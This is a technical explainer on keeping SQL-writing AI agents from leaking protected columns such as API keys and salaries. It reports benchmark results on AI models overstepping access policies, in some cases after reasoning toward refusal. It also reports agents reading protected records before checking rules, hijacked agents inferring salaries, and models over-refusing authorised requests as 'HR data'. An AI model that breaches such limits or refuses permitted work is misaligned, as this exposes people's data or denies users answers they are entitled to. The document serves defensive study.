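A gateway is worth building when the rules depend on information the database doesn't have, such as which employee is using a shared account, the purpose of the request or an application's own policies. It may also be the only option if the company can't change the database's accounts. A small team whose users all have the same access can probably do without a gateway, since the team would have to maintain its parser settings, catalogue and list of functions.

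If the shop uses both controls, the grants should set the widest access the agent can have, and the gateway should narrow it for each user. Each control then blocks some queries that the other allows. A gateway with current definitions blocks queries on the `customer_support` view, which the grant allows, and the grant blocks an ordinary function that reads `key_value` through dynamic SQL. Neither reliably blocks a function that reads the keys with its owner's rights, so the shop still has to review those functions.

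## Making the model follow a column policy

Column grants and gateways block a query after the model has written it. The shop could also put its column policy in the prompt and tell the model to use only permitted columns, or to refuse if it can't answer with those. If the model follows the policy, the account manager gets an answer on the first attempt instead of an error, but the prompt can't stop a query that breaks the policy from running.

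### How often models break a policy they can read

Fei and colleagues measured this with their role-based benchmark, which covers 53 databases with 3,353 columns and has 21,502 combinations of question and role. They gave each model a question, the full schema, the user's role and a list of what that role may access, and the model had to return either a query or a refusal. Each run paired every question with one randomly chosen role, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

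Each response falls into one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What should happen | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answer | Wrote a permitted query with the right result |
| Wrong | Answer | Wrote a permitted query with the wrong result |
| Over-refusal | Answer | Refused |
| Proper refusal | Refuse | Refused |
| Violation correct | Refuse, or answer with a different query | Broke the policy and got the right result |
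| Violation wrong | Refuse, or answer with a different query | Broke the policy and got the wrong result |

A model can break the policy even when the user is entitled to an answer. The account manager is allowed to see when customers last used the API, but a query for `k.*`, which selects every column in `k`, still violates the policy.

The violation rate is the share of all cases that end in either kind of violation:

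| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.61% | 10.49% | 17.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.89% | 7.70% | 13.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.87% | 21.23% | 35.31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.11% | 8.82% | 26.82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding version | 33.60% | 49.90% | 45.17% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.68% | 65.10% | 82.03% |
| Llama3-SQLCoder-8B | 50.41% | 66.19% | Not reported |

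The last two are small open models that anyone can download and run, trained specifically to write SQL. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B refused only 0.08% of the BIRD requests it should have refused, so its violation rate is about what to expect from a model that ignores the policy altogether. Snowflake-R1-7B did about as badly. GPT-5's violation rate on BIRD was roughly a sixth of theirs, still far too high for a database of API keys.

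Violations became more common as questions got harder and needed more joins. Between BIRD's simple questions and its hardest, GPT-5's rate rose from 9.36% to 13.33%, and Llama3-SQLCoder-8B's rose from 61.23% to 81.21%. However, a hard question usually needs more columns, so the role is more likely to lack permission for one of them. GPT-5's rate went from about 15% of Llama3-SQLCoder-8B's to 16%, so GPT-5 hardly got worse at following the policy.

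The violation count includes queries that leak nothing because they use only permitted columns, but that the model wrote when it should have refused the question. On BIRD, Snowflake-R1-7B tried to read a forbidden column in about 38% of cases and wrote a query using only permitted columns instead of refusing in another 26%. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 4.5% and 8.2%. For example, an intern might ask for the average salary in each department and get the number of staff instead. This reveals no salaries, but it answers the wrong question, and neither a grant nor a gateway would catch the mistake.

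### Why accuracy scores miss violations

Most text-to-SQL tests measure execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. The tests run with full access to the database regardless of who is asking, so an unauthorised query with the right result counts as a success.

On Spider, Snowflake-R1-7B had an execution accuracy of 78.14% and GPT-5 had 74.37%. A company choosing between them by accuracy alone would pick Snowflake-R1-7B, whose violation rate was nearly 19 times that of GPT-5.

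Fei and colleagues propose a measure called Safe-EX:

Safe-EX = C / N₊,

where C is the number of correct outcomes and N₊ is the number of cases in which the model should answer. A query counts only if it is both right and permitted. They offer Safe-EX as a single summary of safety and usefulness, but it leaves out every request the model should refuse. Snowflake-R1-7B therefore beats GPT-5 on this measure too, by 76.33% to 67.62% on Spider. Safe-EX is only informative alongside the violation rate.

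### When the reasoning and the query disagree

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Fei and colleagues report that Snowflake-R1-7B often concluded in its reasoning that it should refuse, then wrote a query anyway. Researchers studying refusals had earlier named this pattern the "refusal cliff".

In the researchers' printed example, a user wants to mark certain audits as overdue. The model works out that this requires changing the table, but then outputs a SELECT that only lists the audits. The role isn't allowed to change the table, but its permissions don't appear anywhere in the printed reasoning, so this is a weak example of a model overriding a policy it had understood. The researchers suggest that training may reward finishing a task more than refusing it, but they don't test this or say how often the pattern occurred.

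Klisura and colleagues found that small models such as Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then all or part of a query. If the program running the model only searches the output for SQL, it will find that query and run it. The program should not run any SQL from an output that contains a refusal.

### Hidden columns, examples and further training

Omitting a restricted column such as `key_value` from the schema description doesn't reliably keep the model from using it. Fei and colleagues tested this on BIRD by describing only the tables and columns the role could use. The violation rate of DeepSeek's coding model fell from 49.90% to 40.07%, but GPT-5 mini's rose from 12.68% to 26.77%.

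With the forbidden columns hidden, GPT-5 mini answered more questions it should have refused. The number of its queries that named a real but forbidden column also rose, from about 69 to 144 in each run of 1,534 questions, although the model could no longer see those names. Names like `salary` are easy to guess. Hiding the columns did make the violations less useful to the person asking, because fewer of them returned the right data. For DeepSeek's coding version, the number of violations that returned the right data fell from 329 to 54.

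Adding worked examples to the prompt had no consistent effect. On LiveSQLBench, it helped Gemma 3 27B slightly and made DeepSeek's coding version worse at following the policy.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, reduced violations much more. After training on Spider questions with roles attached, Qwen2.5-14B broke the policy in 4.31% of Spider cases, down from 36.94%. But its Safe-EX fell from 68.74% to 49.54%, mostly because it refused many legitimate requests. On BIRD, which it hadn't trained on, violations fell from 56.19% to 9.07% and Safe-EX from 45.14% to 31.64%. The model apparently learned to refuse more often without getting much better at deciding when to refuse.

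### A second model as verifier

An application can give the finished query and the policy to a second model to judge, instead of asking one model to both write the query and judge it. Klisura and colleagues compared the two designs on versions of Spider and BIRD with four roles per database. They scored the decisions to permit or refuse using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

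With GPT-4o mini both writing and checking the queries, the score rose from 0.797 to 0.877 on Spider and from 0.701 to 0.852 on BIRD. Checking is easier than writing because it only requires listing the columns in a query and comparing them with the policy, but the verifier still has to be a capable model. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o mini's Spider queries, the score fell to 0.671.

The verifier also did worse as the policy got longer. The researchers divided BIRD's policies, which are lists of GRANT statements, into three groups by length and measured how often each design wrongly permitted a query:

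| Average policy length | One model, with examples | Generator and verifier | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

The 33.0% is hard to reconcile with the reported recall of 0.974 for the same verifier and policies. If recall means the share of forbidden requests refused, as the description implies, the verifier could have allowed hardly any of them. The two figures are consistent if recall refers to permitted requests. The trend in the table is therefore probably right, but the F1 scores may describe permits instead of refusals.

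A language model is an odd choice of verifier for a plain list of columns, because a gateway with a parser can check queries against the list without losing accuracy as the list grows. A second model makes more sense for rules that a parser can't apply, such as a requirement that each request fit the user's stated purpose.

### Rules for how a query uses a column

The policies in these tests either open a column to a role or close it. Miyamoto and colleagues define a column-use policy with four settings, which depend on where a column appears in the query:

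| Setting | Output | Join | Filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBLIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CONDITIONONLY | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGGREGATEONLY | No | No | No | Yes |
| HIDDEN | No | No | No | No |

"Output" includes grouping and sorting, and "filter" covers conditions in WHERE and HAVING. The list of permitted aggregates excludes MAX and MIN, which is sensible because the highest salary in a department is an individual employee's salary.

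Write P(c) for the setting of column c, and cols(q) for the pairs (c, ρ) in which query q puts column c to use ρ. The query is safe when

perm(P(c), ρ) is true for every (c, ρ) in cols(q),

where perm looks up the answer in the table.

At the shop, `key_value` and `password_hash` would be HIDDEN, and `staff.salary` could be AGGREGATEONLY. An analyst's agent could then average the salaries but not list them or filter by them. The policy would still allow an average over a department with only one employee.

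These settings permit the reference query for 66.2% of the questions in Spider-CU, the version of Spider that Miyamoto and colleagues labelled for their tests. If every column were either open or hidden, the figure would be 36.8%. This comparison favours the finer policy, because the labelling rules assigned CONDITIONONLY to columns that the reference queries use in joins. The researchers reviewed 40 of the labels by hand and found 36 plausible and 4 borderline. The test did not include any company's own policy.

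### Masking forbidden columns as the model writes

A language model writes a query in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the score of token i. PCC-SQL, the system that Miyamoto and colleagues built, changes these scores before the model chooses a token. At each point where a column name could come next, it does the following:

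1. It reads the unfinished query to find the current clause, the tables in use and any open aggregate function. These determine the use ρ, such as output or filter.
2. It computes the allowed columns, Allowed = {c ∈ Scope | perm(P(c), ρ) is true}, where Scope contains the columns of the tables in use.
3. It sets the score of any token that would lead to another column's name to −∞, which makes that token's probability zero.
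4. The model picks its next token from those that remain.
5. If no column is allowed, PCC-SQL discards the unfinished query and returns a refusal.

Suppose an analyst asks what people in Sales earn, and the model has written `SELECT`. It gives `salary` a probability of 0.60, `AVG(` 0.20, `name` 0.15 and `department` 0.05. `salary` is AGGREGATEONLY, so PCC-SQL removes it from the options. The other probabilities rise in proportion, to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, and the model writes `AVG(`. `salary` is allowed inside the brackets. The finished query returns 61,000, the average for Sales, without listing anyone's pay.

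For the shop, the mask would also have to cover the star in `k.*`.

The researchers compared PCC-SQL with other methods on the 1,034 questions in Spider-CU. "Leaked" is the share of all questions for which the system returned a query that broke the policy. "Coverage" is the share for which it returned a permitted query that ran without error. The last column covers only the 684 questions whose reference query the policy permits.

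| Method | Model | Leaked | Coverage | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.41% | 58.22% | 69.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 30.66% | 50.10% | 58.8% |
| Second-pass verifier | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 12.96% | 28.05% | 34.5% |
| Up to three retries | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48% | 68.38% | 76.9% |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0% | 88.69% | 47.2% |

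The model leaked nothing with PCC-SQL, and this result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because it cannot choose a token that PCC-SQL has removed. The other two open models in the test also leaked nothing with PCC-SQL. The method needed only one pass and about as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. Its guarantee applies to each query separately, so it doesn't cover what someone could work out from several permitted answers.

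### What the guarantee costs

A query that follows the column policy can still return the wrong result. Of the 684 questions with a permitted reference query, PCC-SQL on Qwen 7B produced a safe query for 89.04% but the right result for only 47.2%, so nearly half of those safe queries gave a wrong answer. The same model got 58.8% right with an ordinary prompt. Masking raised the larger Qwen 32B's accuracy from 33.8% to 48.2%, largely because the prompted model had refused many questions it could have answered.

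Coverage also includes the 350 questions whose reference query breaks the policy. PCC-SQL returned a safe query for 88% of them, but the researchers didn't check whether those queries would give users useful information. Someone who asks for individual salaries may find an average useful, provided the agent explains that it changed the question.

PCC-SQL supports only part of SQL. It leaves out:

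- set operations, which combine the results of several queries
- common table expressions, which name an intermediate result for later use
- window functions, which compute values such as rankings across related rows
- CASE expressions, which choose a value according to a condition.

About 8% of the reference queries in Spider-CU and in BIRD-CU, the matching version of BIRD, use at least one of these. The share is probably higher in company analysts' reports. PCC-SQL stops when a query uses SQL that the system does not support.

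PCC-SQL also has to change the model's scores at every token. A company can do this with an open model on its own machines, but the researchers could not do it with Claude, which they used through a hosted service. Many companies would therefore have to give up the stronger model to get the guarantee.

The retry results suggest a better option for a company that already has a gateway. With retries, a program checks each finished query against the policy and tells the model which column it misused and how. Claude Opus 4.5 got 76.9% of the answerable questions right this way, using about a third more tokens than with a single prompt. The remaining 0.48% leakage came from queries that still broke the policy when the retries ran out. If the gateway refused those queries instead of returning them, leakage should fall to zero without losing any permitted answers.

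### What newer models change

Every model in these text-to-SQL tests now has a successor. The closest tests of later models involve general business agents, so they measure how well those models follow access rules but not how often they leak data through SQL.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including GPT 6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 4. Each task gives the agent the same request in two simulated companies, whose records differ in a fact that determines whether the request is authorised. The agent must find that fact and the relevant rule itself.

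In 42 of the 100 tasks, the rules restrict what the agent may read. When reading wasn't authorised, GPT 6.2 Astra read the data anyway in 13.5% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 81.0% and the better Gemini 4 configuration in 81.7%. The agent typically opened the protected record before checking the rule. The Gemini agents then refused the forbidden action every time, but the protected data was already in their context.

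The models did much better when the prompt listed what to check. In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted reading, Zhao and Lin added a checklist of about 60 words that named the policy and the conditions to confirm. Without the checklist, four models handled both versions of a task correctly in 30.6% to 86.1% of attempts. With it, they did so in 97.2% to 100%. A column policy in the prompt resembles the checklist because the model doesn't have to discover the rule. Newer models therefore probably break a stated column policy less often than GPT-5 did. But each model made only 36 attempts with the checklist, too few to reveal a 1% failure rate, which would mean ten violations a day for an agent that answers a thousand questions daily.

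The wording of the rule may matter too. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied protected personal details, such as age or income bracket, into calls to other tools in 66.7% of sessions with no stated rule. The rate was 60.0% with an instruction to minimise data, 46.7% with a ban on specific fields and 26.7% with a rule based on a hierarchy of purposes. Each figure comes from 30 sessions, so the difference between no rule and the instruction to minimise data could easily be chance. The results still suggest that the shop should name `api_keys.key_value` in the prompt instead of asking the agent to be careful with sensitive data.

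Models can also be too cautious, as the developers of Ocean found. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a list of the user's permissions and labels showing who had written each document. The models refused 86% of unauthorised requests but failed to complete 37% of authorised ones. In 22% of the failures the researchers examined, the model cited no missing permission and refused because the data seemed sensitive, with comments such as "this is HR data".

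*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends enforcing field-level rules outside the model, so that the model's output can never expand what a user may read. The shop's database permissions do this. But Siu and colleagues calculate that even a perfect outside check would leave their models handling only 63% of the paired requests correctly, because the check can't make a model carry out an authorised request. A column grant can block the query for `key_value`, but the account manager still depends on the model to write the query for `last_used`.

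## What can be inferred from permitted columns

An agent can follow every column rule and still reveal a protected value. Inference means working out such a value from answers that don't contain it, often with a single subtraction.

### One person's salary from permitted statistics

Suppose the shop labels `staff.salary` AGGREGATEONLY, so an analyst's agent may use it only inside an average or a total. The agent sends this query:

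```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE staff_id = 3;
```

Only one row matches, so the result is 71,000, Priya Nair's salary. Barring `staff_id` from conditions wouldn't help, because she is also the only person in Finance.

Now suppose the shop labels the column CONDITIONONLY instead, so the agent may filter by salary but not print it. The agent asks for two counts:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM staff
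WHERE salary > 60000;

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM staff
WHERE salary > 60000 AND staff_id <> 2;
```

The first query returns 2 and the second returns 1. The second covers the same people except Omar Haddad, so the lower count shows that he earns more than 60,000. If it left out Maya Lindqvist instead, both counts would be 2, which would show that she does not earn more than that.

The view of average salaries by department has the same weakness. Leaving out Finance protects Priya Nair only if nobody can also get the average for the whole company. The company's three employees earn 64,333.33 on average, or 193,000 in total, and the two in Sales earn 122,000 of that, so Priya earns the remaining 71,000. Maya Lindqvist needs only the Sales average of 61,000 to work out Omar Haddad's salary, because she can double it and subtract her own 58,000.

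A query can sometimes reveal a protected column's values without reading that column. If the shop added a `pay_grade` column and paid everyone in a grade the same, the grade would reveal the salary. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on answering queries over partly sensitive data, warns that restricting a query to non-sensitive data can still leak the rest through such dependencies. Whoever writes the allowlist therefore has to consider what each permitted column implies about the others.

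### Why credentials should stay out of conditions

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) distinguishes positive compromise, in which someone learns a confidential value, from negative compromise, in which they learn only that the value is not a particular number or word. Learning that a colleague doesn't earn exactly 60,000 is usually harmless, but each further negative answer about a credential leaves fewer values it could have.

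A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A random 128-bit key is hard to guess because it has so many possible values, but if queries can test conditions on the stored key, the number of answers needed to recover it may grow with its length instead of with the number of possible keys. In *FactGate*, a paper on limiting what an agent can obtain during a task, Wu (2026) calculates that 64 answers can be enough to recover a 64-bit value.

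The shop should therefore bar `key_value` and `password_hash` from conditions as well as from output, as PostgreSQL's column grants do. Storing only digests of the API keys would limit the damage here too.

### Minimum group sizes and trackers

Salaries are harder to protect because the finance team needs statistics about them, and someone may be able to deduce confidential information by combining those statistics. Census agencies had long faced this problem with published tables, and in the 1970s computer scientists began to study it in databases that answer queries on demand. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, call the safeguards against it inference controls. They distinguish these from access controls, which determine who may read which data, and flow controls, which restrict how values pass from one data set to another.

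The most obvious inference control is a minimum group size. In a database of n people with a minimum of k, the system answers a query only if the number of matching people, |C|, satisfies

k ≤ |C| ≤ n − k.

The lower limit blocks the average for `staff_id = 3`. Without the upper limit, anyone could work out one person's value by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

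Denning, Denning and Schwartz show why this isn't enough, using an invented college with 12 members. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. With k = 2, the database rejects queries for the total salary of Dodd alone or of the other 11 people. But it returns a total of $90,000 for the five women, and $75,000 for the four women who aren't computer science professors. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. They call the condition that selects those four women a "tracker".

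This tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for everyone in the database. Any condition that matches between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker, and a questioner can use it to work out the total for any group that the rule blocks, with at most six permitted queries. General trackers are also common. One always exists if the database has at least 4k people and their recorded characteristics divide them into at least 2k + 1 classes. Records about people are usually much more varied than that. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart.

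Raising k above n/4 rules out general trackers, but the database must then refuse queries about any group smaller than a quarter of its members or larger than three quarters. Denning and colleagues describe a method with two trackers that still works up to k = n/3. They conclude that a database can't maintain complete secrecy while giving exact statistics for arbitrary groups.

A minimum group size is still worth having. It takes almost no effort to check, and it stops an honest analyst from accidentally seeing one person's salary by averaging a group of one.

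### Limiting overlap and auditing the sequence

Dodd's salary leaked because the two groups shared all but one member. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, examined what happens if the system limits this overlap. Suppose every query must cover exactly k people, no two queries may share more than r of them, and the questioner already knows l people's values. Working out one more value then takes at least

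1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. Take groups of ten and a questioner who knows only their own salary. If two groups may share nine people, two queries are enough to find a colleague's salary. If they may share only one person, it takes at least nine. A system could therefore protect the data by limiting both the overlap and the number of queries.

But ordinary reports overlap heavily. A total for the whole company includes everyone counted in the total for Sales. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) points out that releasing a total for everyone would rule out most other statistics, and considers the control of no practical interest.

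It is also hard to tell by inspection whether a set of statistics is safe to release. In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, a database on nine political donors releases only 12 totals, each covering three donors. Together, these totals determine every donor's exact contribution.

Query auditing does the calculation instead. The system records the queries it has answered and refuses a new one if the combined answers would reveal somebody's value. Denning and Schlorer describe an "audit expert", devised by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, that does this for totals. It keeps a matrix with a column for each person and rows for the totals that users know or could work out. For the shop's salaries, the calculation looks like this:

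| Total | Maya Lindqvist | Omar Haddad | Priya Nair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sales | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Company minus Sales | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row contains a single 1, so the company and Sales totals together reveal Priya Nair's salary. The system releases whichever total is requested first and refuses the other, so what users can learn depends on the order of their questions.

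The number of steps in each update grows with the square of the number of people, from about a million for 1,000 employees to about a trillion for a million customers. The method also detects only exact disclosure of one person's value, so it would allow answers that together placed a salary within a few hundred dollars.

A refusal can reveal information, a problem that *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* sets out to solve. Suppose the shop also allowed queries for the highest salary, and the analyst has learned that the company's highest is 71,000. The analyst then asks for the highest in Sales. The true answer, 64,000, would show that Priya Nair earns the 71,000, so the auditor refuses. If someone in Sales earned 71,000, the auditor could have answered safely, so an analyst who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that nobody in Sales does. The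 auditor can avoid this by deciding from earlier queries and answers alone, without using the true answer to the new question, but it then has to refuse some questions that would have been harmless.

An administrator can avoid auditing live queries by choosing in advance a fixed set of statistics to release. Census agencies do this when they publish tables, removing the sensitive cells and enough other cells that nobody can recover the sensitive ones by subtraction. The shop could publish either the company average or the Sales average, but not both. The administrator then doesn't need to keep a query history, but the agent can answer only the questions that the published figures cover.

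### Differential privacy

Another approach is to give slightly wrong answers. Denning proposed an early version that computes each statistic from a random sample of the matching records, so that the questioner can't control exactly who is in the group. The relative error shrinks as the group gets larger. But if the system draws a new random error each time someone repeats a query, the average of many answers approaches the true value.

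Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate how much randomness a system needs and how quickly repeated answers wear the protection down. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in whether they contain one particular person's record. Let M be a randomised program that answers a query, and let S be any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

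for every such pair of databases, in either order, and every S. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no answer can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Omar Haddad's record in the database as without it.

A common method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is

b = Δ / ε,

where Δ is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, which is also the average size of the error. The two counts from the staff table, 2 and 1, might come back as 0.7 and 3.1. Their difference reveals very little about Omar Haddad. In a count of 2,000 customers, an error of 2 is only 0.1%.

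A total needs more noise. If the shop caps salaries at 100,000 for the calculation, one person can change the total by up to 100,000, so the noise has a scale of 200,000. That is more than the shop's payroll of 193,000. At a company with 5,000 employees, the same noise would shift the average salary by about 40.

Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups, and Dave and colleagues list it among the safeguards for text-to-SQL systems. It can't serve lookups of single records, so column permissions have to protect those. When the account manager asks when Ana Ruiz last used the API, the answer depends entirely on her record. A differentially private program would have to give nearly the same range of answers whether or not that record existed, so it couldn't reliably give the right date.

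The protection also weakens with use, because the values of ε add up. Twenty answers at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of up to 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. The designer therefore sets a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and the system stops answering when the budget runs out. Some systems make the budget last longer by letting the analyst state the accuracy they need and adding as much noise as that permits. Lahjouji and Colaco note that an agent's budget has to cover the whole session, and they consider combining such budgets with the other protections an agent passes through an open problem.

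### What changes when an agent asks the questions

A person used to have to plan and send 20 queries to combine 20 statistics. Agents routinely send several queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical SQL agent that adds, changes and reruns queries until it decides it has enough data.

This makes accidental inference more likely. Suppose an analyst asks how pay in Finance compares with the rest of the company, but a rule requiring at least two people per group blocks the Finance average. If the company enforces only this lower limit on group size, the agent can fetch the company and Sales totals, subtract Sales from the company total, and report 71,000, which is Priya Nair's salary. Nobody intended to expose it, and a detector that examined each query separately would probably not have flagged either one.

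Wang and colleagues' tests of data agents included two kinds of deliberate inference, with 25 cases each. In the first, the user sends a series of permitted queries and combines the answers. This succeeded in 8% to 44% of cases on the four open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery's agent and none on Databricks'. In the second, the user states a single goal and the agent plans the queries itself. This succeeded in 20% to 40% of cases on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery's and 4% on Databricks'.

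That 4% is one case, but it was the only one of the 150 hijacking cases on Databricks' agent that succeeded. The agent's policy instructions apparently worked better against visibly forbidden requests than against a series of acceptable ones. The success rate also depended on the model. In DB-GPT, the second version succeeded in 40% of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Column grants and ordinary gateways can't catch these sequences, because they judge each query separately. Wu's system, FactGate, is a gateway that keeps a running account instead. A person approves a task, and the task receives three allowances:

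- the number of different values it may receive
- the number of different stored values its answers may depend on
- the number of different conditions and results it may obtain.

Repeating an identical query doesn't use up any of the three allowances. Splitting a query into pages or passing part of the work to another agent doesn't increase them. The gateway releases each result only after checking that all three allowances cover it.

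Wu tested this with language-model agents on a table of ten expense records. The agents had to find a department's largest expense, which was 1,910, but could only ask for counts. With ordinary permissions, all nine runs got close to the amount using about 20 permitted queries, typically narrowing it to a range less than 1 wide. With FactGate, every run had to stop after six successful queries, and the narrowest range any reached was 625 wide. On a legitimate task, FactGate refused an overly broad query in all nine runs, but the agents rewrote it and got the right answer each time. The mechanism worked on this small table, but the test is too limited to predict how agents would behave at a company.

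Keeping this account slows new queries. In Wu's benchmarks, they took between 22 and 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to PostgreSQL, and the slowest took 3.8 seconds. FactGate also supports only part of SQL, because it has to determine exactly which stored values a query depends on. It accepted 55% of 40 new queries that a language model wrote without being told about the restrictions. Subqueries and conditions joined by OR were among the features it rejected.

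Wu states that FactGate limits how much a task can obtain but not what someone can infer from the results. The six counts still narrowed the range, and a larger allowance would have let the agents finish. The allowance also resets when someone approves a new task or the company publishes a new copy of the data.

A control that keeps a history can keep it per service account, per conversation or per person. If the shop's agent uses a service account with a single history, the finance director's questions can use up the intern's budget. If each conversation has its own history, anyone can reset the budget by starting a new one. Keeping a history for each person avoids both problems, but the control must then receive the user's identity, and two colleagues can still combine their answers.

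None of these mechanisms is worth building for a table of three salaries. The shop can deny the agent access to `staff` and give it a single company-wide average that someone has checked by hand.

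## Detecting sensitive content in questions, queries and results

If an agent has to read support messages, column permissions can't protect an API key that a customer has quoted in one. Content-based detection scans the text itself for signs of sensitive data, so it can find the key even though nobody expected one there.

A detector can examine the user's question, the model's SQL or the values the database returns. Checking the question is quickest, because the surrounding program can refuse before the model writes a query. A check on the result can examine the actual data, but it has to run before the program adds the rows to the model's context.

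### Matching words in questions and queries

A simple question detector compares the user's words with a list of sensitive terms. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, describe one that takes its terms from the database's privacy rules, reduces the words of the question to their stems, and scores how close each word is in meaning to each term. It flags the question if

max Sim(t, s) > 0.8,

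where t is any word in the question, s is any sensitive term and Sim is the similarity score.

Scoring by meaning should let the detector connect "wages" with `salary`, which a search for the exact word would miss. But you can't tell from a question's words what the query will return. "How many customers changed their password last month?" contains a sensitive word, but the answer is only a count. The agent's query returned two keys when the account manager had asked only about API use.

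String matching on the SQL searches the query for the names of sensitive columns. It misses a column that the query reaches through `k.*` or a view. Liu and colleagues' version searches the earlier queries in the conversation as well as the current one. They also describe a result monitor, which runs the queries and looks for the sensitive fields in the results.

### Two tests of leak detection

*SecureSQL* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for this task, with 932 samples from 57 databases. Each sample has a privacy rule in ordinary language and a conversation of one or more questions with their queries. The detector must decide whether the conversation breaks the rule. About half of the conversations do, some by asking directly and others through inference, and many of the safe ones closely resemble leaks.

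The best of 15 models, Qwen1.5-32B, judged 61.7% of the samples correctly. It caught 51.3% of the leaks and approved 72.0% of the safe conversations. Five undergraduates, who judged 100 samples each, averaged 94%. The models are now old, but CodeLlama-34B's results show that a high catch rate can be misleading. It caught at least 94% of each type of leak but approved only about 1% of the safe conversations.

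Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on SecureSQL and on their own benchmark, ShieldSQL, which has 540 conversations and nine kinds of leak. They supplied a correct reference query to the two methods that need SQL, so that a badly written query couldn't affect the score. They also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the conversation and write its own SQL.

| Detector | Correct on SecureSQL | Correct on ShieldSQL |
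|---|---|---|
| String matching on the SQL | 37.1% | 60.2% |
| Result monitor | 40.8% | 58.2% |
| Trained 8B model | 64.4% | 84.6% |

Both rule-based detectors scored below the roughly 50% that a system approving everything would get on SecureSQL. The result monitor caught 23.2% of direct requests. It caught only 5.9% of leaks that required reasoning, because an answer that only lets someone infer a value contains nothing to match. String matching blocked more than half of the safe conversations.

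These are simple baselines, and the benchmarks emphasize inference and near misses, so a better-built product monitoring ordinary traffic would probably do better. The 60.2% also looks too low, because Liu and colleagues' scores for the individual categories of ShieldSQL imply about 69%. String matching scored 47.8% when the SQL came from a language model instead of the reference queries.

Liu and colleagues trained their own model on 28,883 conversations about invented databases, which a larger model generated with step-by-step reasoning about both privacy and SQL. The smaller model first learned to imitate these conversations. It then wrote eight answers to each example, and further training favoured answers with both the right verdict and the right SQL. When they left the written reasoning out of the training, the model scored only 68.1% on ShieldSQL.

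ShieldSQL came from the same process that generated the training data, which probably helped the model there. On SecureSQL, the model scored 64.4%, only slightly above the 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a general model without this training. The model caught 45.0% of the direct requests and wrongly blocked 20.9% of the conversations in the main safe category, so the shop couldn't rely on it to keep API keys private.

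### What a value shows about itself

A detector can also examine the returned values without knowing which columns are sensitive. The simplest method is to look for patterns, such as the @ sign and domain name in an email address, or the few characters that some companies put at the start of all their API keys.

Numbers can be hard to classify by format alone. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector for personally identifiable information (PII). In one of the paper's examples, 4111 1111 1111 1111 has the format of a payment card number, and only the surrounding words show that it is an order number.

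Card numbers do have a checksum. To check it, you double every second digit, starting from the right, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add up all the digits. In a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10. For the number above, the doubled digits contribute 22 and the others 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. But one random number in ten also passes, so in a table with a million random 16-digit order numbers, about 100,000 would look like valid card numbers.

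For keys and tokens, detectors often measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The password `sunshine` has an entropy of 2.5 bits per character, and the random string `7f3ac81d` has 3. Such a small gap is little use for telling them apart. Longer strings give a better estimate, but ordinary English has about 4.1 bits per letter, more than the 4-bit maximum for a string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). A detector therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of string.

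A random string isn't necessarily secret. Order identifiers and digests can be as random as API keys. If the shop replaces its keys with digests, a randomness detector may start flagging that column even though it is now nearly harmless.
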